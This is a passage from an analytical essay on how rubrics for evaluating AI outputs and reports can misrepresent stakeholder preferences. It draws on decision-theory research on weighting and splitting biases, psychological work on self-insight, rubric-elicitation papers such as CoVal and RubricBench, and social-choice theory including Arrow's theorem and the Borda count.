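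Two people can agree on weights that misrepresent their preferences. When two annotators wrote rubrics for the same 20 tasks in *ARCANE*, their weights differed by an average of 3.2 points. They evidently had similar ideas about what deserved points, but if both judged each criterion's importance without considering its range, they could agree on the wrong trade-offs between criteria.

### Splitting one criterion into three

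How an author divides the criteria can also change their influence. In the hospital's rubric, formatting is worth 5 points out of 100 and identifying the top revenue and expense categories is worth 15. A report that fails only on formatting scores 95, while one that fails only on the categories scores 85.

The author then decides that "polished formatting" is too vague and replaces it with three criteria, for fonts, headings and spacing. If each gets five points, formatting is now worth 15 points out of 110. A report that fails all three scores 95 out of 110, or 86 per cent, the same as the report with the wrong categories. The ten-point difference is gone, although neither the reports nor the manager's preferences have changed.

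The effect is larger with equal weights. Under nine equally weighted criteria, the two reports tie at 8 out of 9. After the split there are 11 criteria, and the badly formatted report scores 8 out of 11 (73 per cent), while the report with the wrong categories scores 10 out of 11 (91 per cent).

The author could avoid this by dividing the original five points among the three new criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether people do so. Participants weighted the same three objectives, presented as three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, although it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgements. Weber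 and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes people notice it more and think of it more easily.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) later qualified the finding in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, pointing out that an average across a large group may not describe any individual in it, and that averaging itself pulls weights towards equality. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. The direction of the effect for a particular manager is therefore hard to predict.

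One possible mechanism is that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on this idea to estimate and correct the bias. Suppose the manager moves only halfway from equal weights to the 5 per cent that formatting deserves. With nine criteria, she starts formatting at 11 per cent and stops at 8, but if formatting is split into three criteria, their combined weight starts at 27 per cent and ends at 16.

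If that is how rubric authors behave, criteria that are easy to split into checkable parts will gain influence relative to the others. Ten checks on formatting are easier to write than ten on whether a recommendation is wise. *ARCANE* tells authors to make criteria "independent", but this means only that the criteria should not be redundant. Separate checks on fonts, headings and spacing meet that requirement and can still triple the weight of formatting.

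### The case for rough weights

There is a strong argument that none of this matters much. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence that even crude weights predict well, and often better than experts do. One study used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of a student's first university to predict how teachers would later rate graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The equally weighted sum of the three correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's judgement, available in comparable form for only 23 of the 111 students, correlated at 0.19.

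He also reported results for weights that were random except for having the right sign. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five studies.

| What the study predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
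| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining the information. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features they recorded did. A rubric divides the work in the same way, with people supplying the criteria and arithmetic combining them.

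The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products, so the true formula consisted entirely of interactions. A plain sum of the three qualities still reached 0.97, because more of any quality always raised the value, even though the amount of the increase depended on the other two.

Dawes states this as a condition. A higher value on each variable must predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others. The recommendations example violates this condition, and the resulting errors are easy to miss in a correlation. Suppose the four reports are equally common and the manager's true utilities for them are 30, 20, 0 and −10. The plain sum gives them 30, 20, 0 and 10. It correlates at 0.85 with her utilities and orders five of the six pairs correctly, but it always ranks the last report, which could lead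 the board to act on wrong figures, above the third.

A further condition is that the variables should not be negatively correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, as Dawes notes, so it makes little difference which is weighted more. In general, the two sums correlate at (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between X and Y. If r is −0.5, they correlate at only 0.50. If r is −0.8, they do not correlate, and a report's score with one set of weights does not help predict its score with the other.

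Criteria often conflict. Thorough reports tend to be long, and cautious recommendations tend to be less actionable. Conflict also becomes more common as reports improve. Once the evaluator discards every report that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, choosing among the rest involves trade-offs. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a bullet after policymakers failed to agree on the relative weights of stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. But he adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weights would have picked one of those eight. The weights therefore affected only the choice among those eight.

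Giving every criterion one point also differs slightly from the equal weighting that Dawes recommends. He standardised the variables first, so that each varied by the same amount, and warned that adding variables as different as test scores and grades would otherwise be meaningless. When every criterion is worth one point, a criterion that 98 per cent of reports pass varies much less than one that half of them pass, so it contributes less to differences in the reports' total scores.

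Finally, the random weights did about as well as models that researchers had fitted to the judgements of particular experts. This is useful if the goal is to predict grades, but it is a problem if the rubric is meant to express the manager's own preference. If two managers with different priorities would get almost the same scores, it is hard to tell from the scores how their preferences differ.

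### When graders disagree with their own criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, criticises analytic grading, in which a marker scores work on criteria chosen in advance and then combines the scores. A teacher may find an essay brilliant even though it is not outstanding on every criterion, or find one mediocre overall that does well on all of them. Sadler thinks separate criteria cannot capture the full complexity of such judgements, partly because some of what matters becomes apparent only when the marker reads the work. He favours judging the whole first and explaining the judgement afterwards.

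Defenders of analytic scoring reply that published criteria help students understand the task and see why they lost marks. The criteria also tie a grade to the student's own work rather than to its rank among everyone else's. And a holistic judgement may be wrong because the marker was tired or let elegant prose hide a weak argument. Assessment research cited by Dhole and colleagues suggests that criteria work better when markers also have training or worked examples, and that markers can fall back on their overall impressions when criteria are vague.

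The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Openness and consistency are good reasons to use a rubric, but a rubric can have both and still rank essays differently from an expert who is judging well. Dawes could check who was right against grades and survival times, which do not depend on the judge's opinion. There is often no such outcome for checking a teacher's verdict on an essay or the manager's preference between two reports.

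The manager can still find out why a verdict differs from a score. In the UTA method, which Bouyssou and Pirlot describe, she ranks some reports she knows well. Each preference becomes an inequality in which the points are the unknowns, and a computer checks whether any set of points satisfies all the inequalities. If one does, the original weights were at fault, although many other sets will usually fit too and may rank new reports differently. If none does, she can examine the conflicting comparisons. She may decide that one was a slip, or notice that the value of recommendations depends on the figures and rewrite the criterion.

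With only a few comparisons and nine weights to adjust, the computer will often find weights that fit them even if her preferences are not additive. The sample should therefore include reports that are likely to expose an interaction between criteria, such as two that contain the same wrong figures but differ in whether they tell the board what to do.

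## What is lost between a stakeholder and the rubric

The third premise is that elicitation can find a weighted list that expresses the hospital manager's preferences, if such a list exists. There are three main ways to elicit a rubric. A system can question her and write a rubric from her answers, researchers can ask a crowd to write and rate criteria, or a program can infer criteria from the reports people chose. Each method can miss things she wants and add criteria that came from somebody else.

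### Answering a system's questions

Suppose the manager wants the report to be honest with the board about the overspending on temporary staff. For that honesty to earn points, the system must ask a question that brings it to mind, she must mention it, and the system must turn it into a criterion a verifier can check. The last step can fail even if she speaks plainly. The system may turn "be honest about our mistakes" into "includes a section on risks", which is easier to verify, but a report could meet that criterion without mentioning temporary staff.

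The system also has a reason to ask little. Masters and colleagues want their interviewing model to maximise

stakeholder's utility − λ₁ × burden of the questions − λ₂ × cost of computation

The burden grows with the number or complexity of the questions, and λ₁ sets how heavily it is penalized. Some penalty makes sense because a busy manager will not answer forty questions. But the larger λ₁ is, the more the model gains by guessing her answers instead of asking. The model also learned from dialogues in which another language model wrote the stakeholder's replies to fit a finished rubric, but the manager has no such rubric to consult.

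People also leave things unsaid. *Elicitive User Interfaces*, a 2026 paper on how interfaces can draw wishes out of their users, includes a questionnaire that asks participants whether they wanted anything different but never told the system. The reasons they can pick include not knowing how to say it, not finding it worth the effort and not thinking the system could do it. The manager might keep quiet for any of these reasons, and the finished rubric would not show that anything was missing.

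For additions, the same questionnaire asks participants whether each suggestion or question from the system was already on their mind, gave them the idea, or didn't matter to them either way. If a model asks the manager whether she would like a comparison with neighbouring hospitals, she may well say yes. The rubric then gains a criterion, perhaps worth ten points, for something she wouldn't have missed if it had been left out. The criterion may still be a good one, but anyone who reads the rubric as a record of what she wanted beforehand will be wrong about those ten points. Asking her the same question about each criterion would reveal the mistake.

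### Collecting criteria from a crowd

In *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues gave each participant up to 20 synthetic questions instead of having participants bring their own. The questions were based on parts of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour that people could plausibly dispute. A language model generated different views of what an ideal answer would be, then wrote the answers to be ranked.

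Supplying six ready-made criteria with each question helps people get started, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it may also anchor them or fail to bring up concerns specific to the question. Participants seem to have had plenty to add, since the average question ended up with 15.4 criteria. However, they didn't see what others had written, so if one person thought of a criterion that everyone else would have endorsed, only that person rated it.

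Language models then cleaned the entries, removing any that ignored the instructions, such as "+1", or were irrelevant, unclear, too subjective to apply or contradictory. One contradictory entry was "be neutral and take a position on one side". Its author may have wanted an answer that sets out both sides fairly and then reaches a verdict, which is a reasonable request. A similar but better-worded criterion, for thorough information on the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion", survived in the list for the question about a universal basic income. The filter therefore probably favours people who write clearly, whether or not they care more.

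Hitzig and colleagues point out that participants differ in how well they can articulate what they want and how much effort they put in, and that the models used for cleaning have idiosyncrasies. They added human review as a safeguard. They released both the long lists and a version with at most four criteria per question, so readers can check what the shortening removed.

Participants wrote their criteria just after ranking the answers, so the criteria partly describe judgements they had already made. Psychologists have studied how reliable such descriptions are.

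### How well people know their own reasons

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

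Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the stocking experiment proves less than it seems to. Position may have affected choices indirectly, by determining which pair people looked at last, so a shopper could truthfully report how she compared the pairs without knowing that position had influenced her. A rubric for stockings should leave position out anyway, because no shopper would endorse it as a criterion.

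An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, also from 1977, is closer to rubric writing. Participants read about a woman applying for a job and judged her on several qualities. Different groups read versions that varied details such as whether she was attractive, had a strong academic record or had spilled coffee during the interview. The researchers compared the groups to measure how much each detail changed the judgements. Participants' reports of what had influenced them bore little relation to these effects, except when they judged her intelligence. But the reports closely matched the guesses of other people who had never read about the woman. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement by consulting a shared theory of what ought to affect it.

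If the manager produces her criteria this way, her rubric will look sensible, and a colleague would write a similar one. This could partly explain why the annotators' weights in *ARCANE* differed only slightly. Two people can agree on what a good report should contain even when their actual choices depend on something else.

Studies of "policy capturing" test stated weights directly. A person judges many cases that vary in several features, then states how much weight she thinks she gave each feature. The researcher compares her answer with the weights estimated by regression from her judgments. People commonly overstate the weight they give minor features and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. The hospital's rubric spreads its 100 points over nine criteria, but the manager's choices might depend almost entirely on two. Slovic, Dan Fleissner and Scott Bauman studied 13 stockbrokers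 in 1972 and found that those who had been in the business longer tended to describe their own weighting less accurately.

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later found, however, that many participants could pick out their own estimated weights from a list that included other people's. The apparent lack of insight may therefore come partly from the difficulty of putting what one knows into numbers. An evaluator could fit several candidate rubrics and ask the manager which one best describes her judgments.

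Giving reasons for a choice can also change it. In "Thinking Too Much", Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts from the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others answered unrelated questions. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average among those who gave no reasons and 0.11 among those who did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people concentrate on whatever is easy to put into words and adjust their liking to fit.

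The experts' ranking is a questionable standard, because a student may simply like the jam they ranked 44th. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoided this objection by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster and were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

If a manager writes a rubric on Monday and picks reports that agree with it on Tuesday, writing the rubric may have changed what she picks. *CoVal* asks for the choice first, so writing the rubric can't affect that choice. It can still affect later ones, and by the last of 20 questions a participant may have had a good deal of practice at thinking in criteria.

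### Criteria that change during grading

People often find that they want different criteria once they start using the ones they have. Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where nine software practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to check how well a language model had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote a test for each, asked participants to mark outputs with a thumbs up or down, and kept the tests that agreed best with their marks.

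As the participants graded more outputs, they changed what they meant by existing criteria and which criteria they wanted. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Two of the nine chose to grade some outputs before selecting any criteria, and one of them said that grading revealed rules that could not be inferred from the task description. Some of the others regretted starting with criteria, and one said that the tool "should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

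Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. The model may have correctly predicted what they wanted, or reading its list may have shaped it. The study was small, lasted about an hour per person and used a simple task, so it shows that drift occurs but gives little idea of how much to expect from a hospital manager.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) later separated the two stages in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for three scenarios each, first from the prompt alone and again after reading a model's output. Five language models did the same. The criteria drifted between the stages here too. Experts concentrated on facts and preventing misconceptions, often before they had seen any output, while ordinary users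 cared more about usability and presentation.

The three sources' criteria became more alike after they read the output, because all three began writing criteria about features it contained. This convergence could be mistaken for agreement about what matters. Experts added criteria in response to errors, and ordinary users did so in response to gaps. The models did not react to such problems, and Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could build an output's flaws into the standard used to judge it.

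If the manager writes her criteria before reading any real reports, she will leave out things she would notice only in one. Reading a single report first may make the rubric fit that report too closely, so it is safer to read several that differ. Attune, a scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), compares outputs to find what those with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest. The manager should also go back to the reports she graded first, since she may have judged them by criteria she has since dropped.

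When a stakeholder's criteria drift, a rubric fixed at the start would differ from the one she would accept at the end, whether the drift reveals a preference she already had or creates a new one.

### When a model writes the criteria

If people find it hard to list their criteria, a model could write them from the request alone. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of AI responses from existing datasets in which people had already marked the better response. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing either response. They included requirements the user had left implicit, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

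Two human annotators and the language model Gemini tried to identify the better response in each of 100 randomly chosen pairs, using either the human criteria or criteria Gemini had written. The table shows how often they were right.

| Judge | With human-written criteria | With Gemini-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The humans were presumably just as capable in both conditions, so their 31-point drop suggests that the model's criteria misled them. In one case, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required a response to ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, which favoured a response that assumed 3 per cent.

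Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' criteria with the human ones. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 per cent of the criteria they wrote matched nothing on the human list. They call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't write it. But the human lists were clearly more useful. With only two human criteria per instruction, picked at random, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent, against 58.0 per cent with its own full rubric.

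The benchmark is difficult by design. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs with complex instructions, pairs that require close attention to the reasoning, and pairs in which the worse response looks better, for instance because it is at least one and a half times as long or more neatly formatted. Without a rubric, the seven models in their main comparison were right only 39 to 57 per cent of the time. The 31-point gap was therefore measured on hard cases and could be much smaller on ordinary ones.

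The human criteria had also been filtered. Two annotators wrote separate lists, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only what reflected a consensus and deleting anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The 92.0 per cent therefore comes from rubrics without the contested criteria. In the hospital, the manager and the board might disagree about exactly that kind of criterion, such as whether a frank tone is a virtue. No one judged the 100 pairs without a rubric either, so we can't tell how much the good criteria helped the human judges and how much they would have got right anyway.

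The annotators in *RubricBench* had not written the instructions themselves, so they had to infer what a user would want, just as the models did. The paper is good evidence that experts inferred this better than the models available in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about how much of a stakeholder's own view a rubric captures when she answers the questions herself.

### Working backwards from choices

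If people describe their reasons badly, one could fit a rubric to their choices instead. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) starts with pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that might explain the preference. A model then judges the pair using only those criteria. If it picks the wrong response, the criteria are revised, for up to ten rounds. A second stage pools the criteria and picks a varied subset, which another model organises into general themes with specific tips. In the main experiment, 70 pairs were enough to produce five themes, such as factual accuracy and clarity.

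The loop finds criteria that lead a model to the right answer, but other criteria, perhaps many, could also explain the choice. The second stage then selects for variety, measured by how differently the criteria read, and ignores how much anybody cared about them. An unusual wish that mattered a great deal to one person is unlikely to become one of five general themes.

The paper's result may depend little on who made the choices. One version of the rubric came from human preferences and another from GPT-4's. With the largest model as judge, the two versions averaged 89.07 and 89.10 per cent across four benchmarks, compared with 87.04 per cent without a rubric. *Auto-Rubric* takes the match as a sign that the method captures fundamental patterns shared by human and AI judgements. That may be right, since most people want answers to be accurate and clear. But a rubric that is much the same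 whether humans or GPT-4 made the choices cannot contain much that is particular to a given stakeholder.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a step between the person and the rubric by starting from a reward model, a model trained on many human choices to predict which response people will prefer. Its method, ARGO, generates rubrics, gives each to a language model acting as judge, and uses reinforcement learning to favour rubrics that make the judge agree with the reward model. The resulting rubric describes the reward model, so it reflects people's preferences only indirectly.

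This extra step seems to help. For one group of users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's outputs reached about 76 per cent accuracy on new examples, against about 64 per cent for rubrics fitted to the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise, but it might also smooth out real differences between people, or preferences that hold only in some contexts. They generally measure accuracy as agreement with the reward model, and if they did so here, the comparison favours the rubrics fitted to it.

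ARGO is meant to make reward models easier to inspect, and it seems well suited to that. The rubric for ordinary users gave high weight to concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and it rewarded accepting the user's premise in a confident tone. The users had probably never asked for inaccurate answers. A second rubric, from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, gave more weight to accuracy and short, direct answers. Sodhi and colleagues conclude that what people prefer is not automatically what they intend, so a developer should read the fitted rubric before adopting it.

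The search also removed some structure from the rubrics. Early rubrics for the experts contained gates, such as a cap on the overall score for an answer with invented citations. Later ones dropped most of the gates and explicit weights, left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreed better with the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the gates were easy for the judge to misapply. If the manager does want wrong figures to override everything else, such a search could discard her rule because the judge applies it badly.

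Both methods depend on a judge that responds to the wording of the criteria, and judges do not always do so. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the response unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8 per cent of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2 per cent for those written by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. Other judges may also do better. But when the rubric has little effect on a judge's verdicts, a good match with people's choices mostly reflects the judge's built-in preferences and is wrongly credited to the criteria.

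*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rubric, which people may have written, and extends it during training. A language model, rather than people, compares pairs of responses, looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and writes new weighted criteria for them.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a short argument. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which are in the rubric and some of which are missing:

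true reward = (points from criteria in the rubric) + (points from missing criteria)

If the rubric omits disclosure of the shortfall, worth 20 points, and a clear summary, worth 5, its score can be wrong by at most 25. The paper proves that the error in each training step is also bounded by a multiple of this total, so finding missing criteria tightens the bound. The argument assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are genuine and correctly weighted. If the model adds a 10-point criterion that the manager does not care about, the score can also err in the other direction, by giving a report 10 points for meeting it.

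In their experiments, the additions helped on the whole. They trained a small model with and without the new criteria and scored it on held-out tasks using only human-written rubrics. Adding the criteria raised its score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general tasks and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. The gains are modest, but at least some of the new criteria must have pushed the model towards what the human authors valued.

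### One choice, two explanations

Inference from choices has a deeper problem, which better judges and more data would not solve. On Monday the manager forwards the brief report instead of the full one. Here are two explanations:

- She prefers the brief report, and she picks what she prefers.
- She prefers the full report, and she picks the opposite of what she prefers.

The second is absurd, but it fits her choice exactly as well as the first, and it would go on fitting however many choices she made. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann set out the general problem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018). They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function R, which says what a person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the result, p(R). If p always picks the best option and q always picks the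 worst, then

p(R) = q(−R)

so the same behaviour is compatible with opposite preferences. It is also compatible with having no preferences at all and acting from fixed habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not single out the right one. Someone who picks the best option by her preferences behaves just like someone with the opposite preferences who picks the worst, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. A true account of a person, including her biases and lapses of attention, is also likely to be more complicated than a false one in which everything she does is exactly what she wants. To separate preferences from errors, an observer needs some assumption about which behaviour counts as an error.

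People infer each other's wishes every day because they share many such assumptions, for example that the manager isn't trying to get the report she likes least. Inference becomes difficult in practice when two explanations of a choice are both believable. She may have forwarded the brief report because she values brevity, or because she was busy and did not notice that it left out the shortfall. The rubric would need a criterion on length in the first case and on disclosure in the second.

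When Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to web pages, the fitted rubric put visual layout above usability, and the reward model gave a higher score to an attractive page whose buttons did not work. The raters may have cared more about looks than about working buttons, or they may never have clicked the buttons. The reward model was also trained on comparisons of how pages looked, so the raters may have answered a narrower question than "which page is better?" Fitting the rubric more closely to their choices would not show which of these explanations is right.

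New evidence can sometimes show what the rubric should reward. The raters could use the pages before choosing, and the evaluator could show the manager both reports again and point out the shortfall that one leaves out. If she now picks the full report, the rubric should give points for disclosure. This assumes that her second choice is a better guide to her preferences than her first. The assumption is reasonable, but it comes from the evaluator, and no record of her choices could have supplied it.

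## One rubric for stakeholders who disagree

The hospital's board wants the report to give a verdict on the rural clinic, the finance office wants to trace every figure to the accounts, and the ward heads want the report to explain why they needed temporary staff. The fourth premise is that one score can represent all these groups' preferences. Even if each group could state its preferences perfectly, someone would still have to combine them, usually by averaging.

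### When strong opinions cancel out

Suppose 20 people rate the criterion "takes a clear stance" on *CoVal*'s scale from −10 to 10. Twelve give it +8 and eight give it −10. The mean is

(12 × 8 − 8 × 10) / 20 = 0.8

All 20 people feel strongly about this criterion, but it barely affects the score because their ratings average 0.8. A short history of the topic, which everybody rates +1, would count for more. A rating of 0.8 means that a clear stance is very slightly desirable, which nobody in the group believes.

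The mean is also fragile. If an opponent replaces one supporter, it becomes −0.1, and the rubric starts to penalise answers for taking a stance. The median would stay at +8, but only because it doesn't depend on how strongly the opponents object.

Averaging works well when people disagree because they make random errors about something that has a right answer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on combining human feedback, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that common training methods treat raters as interchangeable and conflicting answers as noise around a shared truth. The 20 people above may all have answered accurately, in which case there is no shared right answer for 0.8 to estimate.

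### CoVal's two scoring rules

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of their criteria, each with its own scoring rule. *CoVal-full* keeps all the usable criteria, even those that contradict each other. Each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

mean signed rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The total is then divided by the highest possible score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but 16 raters count only twice as much as one.

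Participants never saw each other's criteria, so about nine of the 15 criteria on an average question each depend on a single person's rating. The table compares *CoVal-full*'s rule with two simpler ones.

| Rule | "Takes a clear stance" (20 raters, mean 0.8) | One participant's own criterion (1 rater, +10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.8 | 10 |
| *CoVal-full* | 1.7 | 10 |
| Sum of ratings | 16 | 10 |

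Under *CoVal-full*, a criterion that one person strongly supports counts about six times as much as the issue that divides all 20 people. The other 19 were not asked about that criterion and might strongly oppose it.

*CoVal-core* is much shorter. Language models, with human review, reword the criteria so that all have positive weights, merge redundant ones, and select up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

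The published example about a universal basic income shows how the two versions differ. Four of the 13 criteria in the full list reward evidence from places that have tried such a policy, so an answer can earn points four times for much the same thing. Another criterion is for taking a "clear, one‑sided stance" and has a negative mean, so an answer that takes one loses points. The example gives only the sign of the mean, so readers can't tell whether stakeholders were almost evenly split or almost all opposed.

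Under the core list, a response should give evidence, present pros and cons that let users reach their own conclusion, and discuss work incentives, without implying that poorer people are lazy. The list no longer includes a clear stance, so it leaves out the preference of anyone who wanted one and doesn't show that stakeholders disagreed.

*CoVal-full* gives extra influence to people who write their own criteria and rate them emphatically, while *CoVal-core* favours criteria that are popular and uncontroversial. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core list often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. They add that when people are split, any single score reflects a particular compromise, and a low score may not indicate a flaw in the model.

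The choice of rule made little difference in their follow-up study, where the two versions ranked about 90 per cent of pairs of answers the same way. But those answers were all variants of the crowd's favourite, so probably few of them took an unpopular side.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn several people's rankings into one acceptable ranking. Suppose the three groups at the hospital rank three reports as follows.

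| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | A | B | C |
| Finance office | B | C | A |
| Ward heads | C | A | B |

Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each group is consistent, but the majority goes round in a circle. Arrow required a procedure to avoid this and to meet four other conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out:

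- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces an ordering, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
- No one person's strict preferences always prevail.
- How it ranks A against B depends only on how people rank those two.

He proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options.

Rubrics with numerical ratings can avoid this result, because Arrow's procedures use only the order of people's preferences. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to avoid it is to use richer information that allows comparisons between people. Suppose that everyone rates every criterion on a common scale, and that each person's satisfaction with a report is the sum of her ratings for the criteria it meets. If each criterion's weight is its average rating, a report's score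 equals the group's average satisfaction with it. Ranking reports by this score always produces an ordering, never overrides a unanimous preference, and compares any two reports without reference to a third.

Neither *CoVal* rule guarantees that an answer everyone prefers will score higher. Suppose one person rates "cites evidence" +10 and 15 others rate it +2. The first person also writes in "uses an analogy" and rates it +9, while the others don't care about analogies. All 16 would prefer an answer that only cites evidence to one that only uses an analogy. *CoVal-full* gives the evidence 2.5 × 2 = 5 points and the analogy 9, so the analogy answer wins.

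*CoVal-core* can make a similar mistake because it weights its criteria equally. Suppose everybody rates one criterion at 10 and two others at 3 each. They would all prefer an answer that meets only the first criterion to one that meets only the other two, but *CoVal-core* would give the preferred answer one out of four and the other two out of four. These cases are artificial, but an evaluator could check for real ones by applying each participant's own ratings to the answers.

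Rubrics that a program fits to people's choices have the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues about scores that, like a rubric's, are weighted sums of features. The one set of weights that best fits everyone's comparisons can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every person prefers.

### Comparing strength of feeling

Averaging ratings escapes Arrow's theorem only if the ratings mean the same thing from one person to the next. Suppose the eight opponents of a clear stance tend to use the ends of any scale, and their −10 reflects the same strength of feeling as a supporter's −6. The corrected mean is 2.4. If instead the supporters exaggerate, and their +8 should be +5, the corrected mean is −1. There is no way to tell from the ratings alone which correction is right, and so whether the rubric should reward a clear stance or penalise it.

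An evaluator could rescale everyone's ratings to have the same spread, but this assumes that everybody cares equally about the question. A fixed scale also limits how strong a preference people can express, so a patient who will lose her clinic and a board member who dislikes the report's tone can both answer −10.

*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) examines the old claim that group decisions require comparing welfare between people. It concludes that the claim is false on a narrow reading, but that a broader version still holds. Majority voting, for example, needs no such comparisons, but it can produce the cycle above. Averaging ratings does require them, even if the person averaging doesn't say so.

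Even when ratings are comparable, the mean is only one way to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the values favours the more equal response. For two people, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. This rule needs the individual ratings, so an evaluator who keeps only the mean cannot apply it.

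Averaging also rewards exaggeration. A participant who mildly opposes a clear stance, and whose true rating is −3, can pull the mean further in her direction by writing −10. *CoVal*'s participants had little reason to do this, since nothing they cared about depended on the score. The ward heads might have a reason if the rubric determines how the board hears about their overspending.

### What pooled comparisons measure

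Many systems avoid ratings and ask people only which of two responses they prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a developer pools these answers. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who gave each answer.

The standard method gives each response a score u and predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

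e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

It then adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the data as well as possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The result holds, roughly, because the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, which is its Borda count, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each response that can be adjusted freely.

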